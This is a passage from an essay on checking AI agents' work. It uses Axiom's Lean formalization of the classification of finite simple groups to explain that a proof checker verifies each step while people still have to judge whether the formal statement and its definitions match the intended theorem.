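All these designs still require a person to judge the agent's work. In mathematics, a computer can do much more of the judging, as it did for the Kepler conjecture. A computer-checked proof is a useful extreme case of delegated work, though this comparison does not come from the research on these designs.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project of this kind by Axiom Math, an AI company. The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each has a reverse. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of these building blocks, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

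The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The result has about 43.1 million lines. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need almost 500 days to finish.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, checked every logical step. Nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whereas people using HANSEL still failed to correct about a third of the agent's wrong answers. The formalization also exposed problems in the published articles. Most were small, but 34 were noteworthy, and the project had to prove one result, the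 Unbalanced Group Theorem, by a different route from the published argument.

But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the classification.

These two jobs are separate enough that van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote the statement in Lean years before anyone had a complete formal proof. He added an assumption that let him leave proofs out. The statement that every finite simple group is cyclic of prime order or belongs to one of the other kinds on the list takes only a few lines. But each kind needs a definition, and a mistake in a definition could go unnoticed. If someone accidentally defined "sporadic group", the name for the 26 exceptions, so broadly that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove and Lean would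 accept it. Lean would also accept a proof that relied on van Doorn's assumption, which makes any statement provable, so a reader has to check the assumptions too.

This is a much smaller job than reading 43.1 million lines, and mathematicians have ways to make it easier. One is to prove familiar facts about the objects being defined. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 exceptions and eight of the families, and proves how many elements each group has and that it is simple. A definition that produces a group of the expected size is more likely to be the intended one. Another way is to link the formal version to the familiar one. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry and links every formal definition and theorem to the original text, so mathematicians can compare them.

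In Norman's terms, the proof checker does almost all the evaluation of the path. The user still has to cross the semantic distance between the formal statement and what they wanted to know, and a longer or better proof doesn't shorten that distance.

Most tasks people give to agents have no formal statement. For the apartment in Detroit, a program could confirm that no listing under the website's student filter costs less than $600 a month. The student would still have to decide whether that filter matches what they meant by "for a student".
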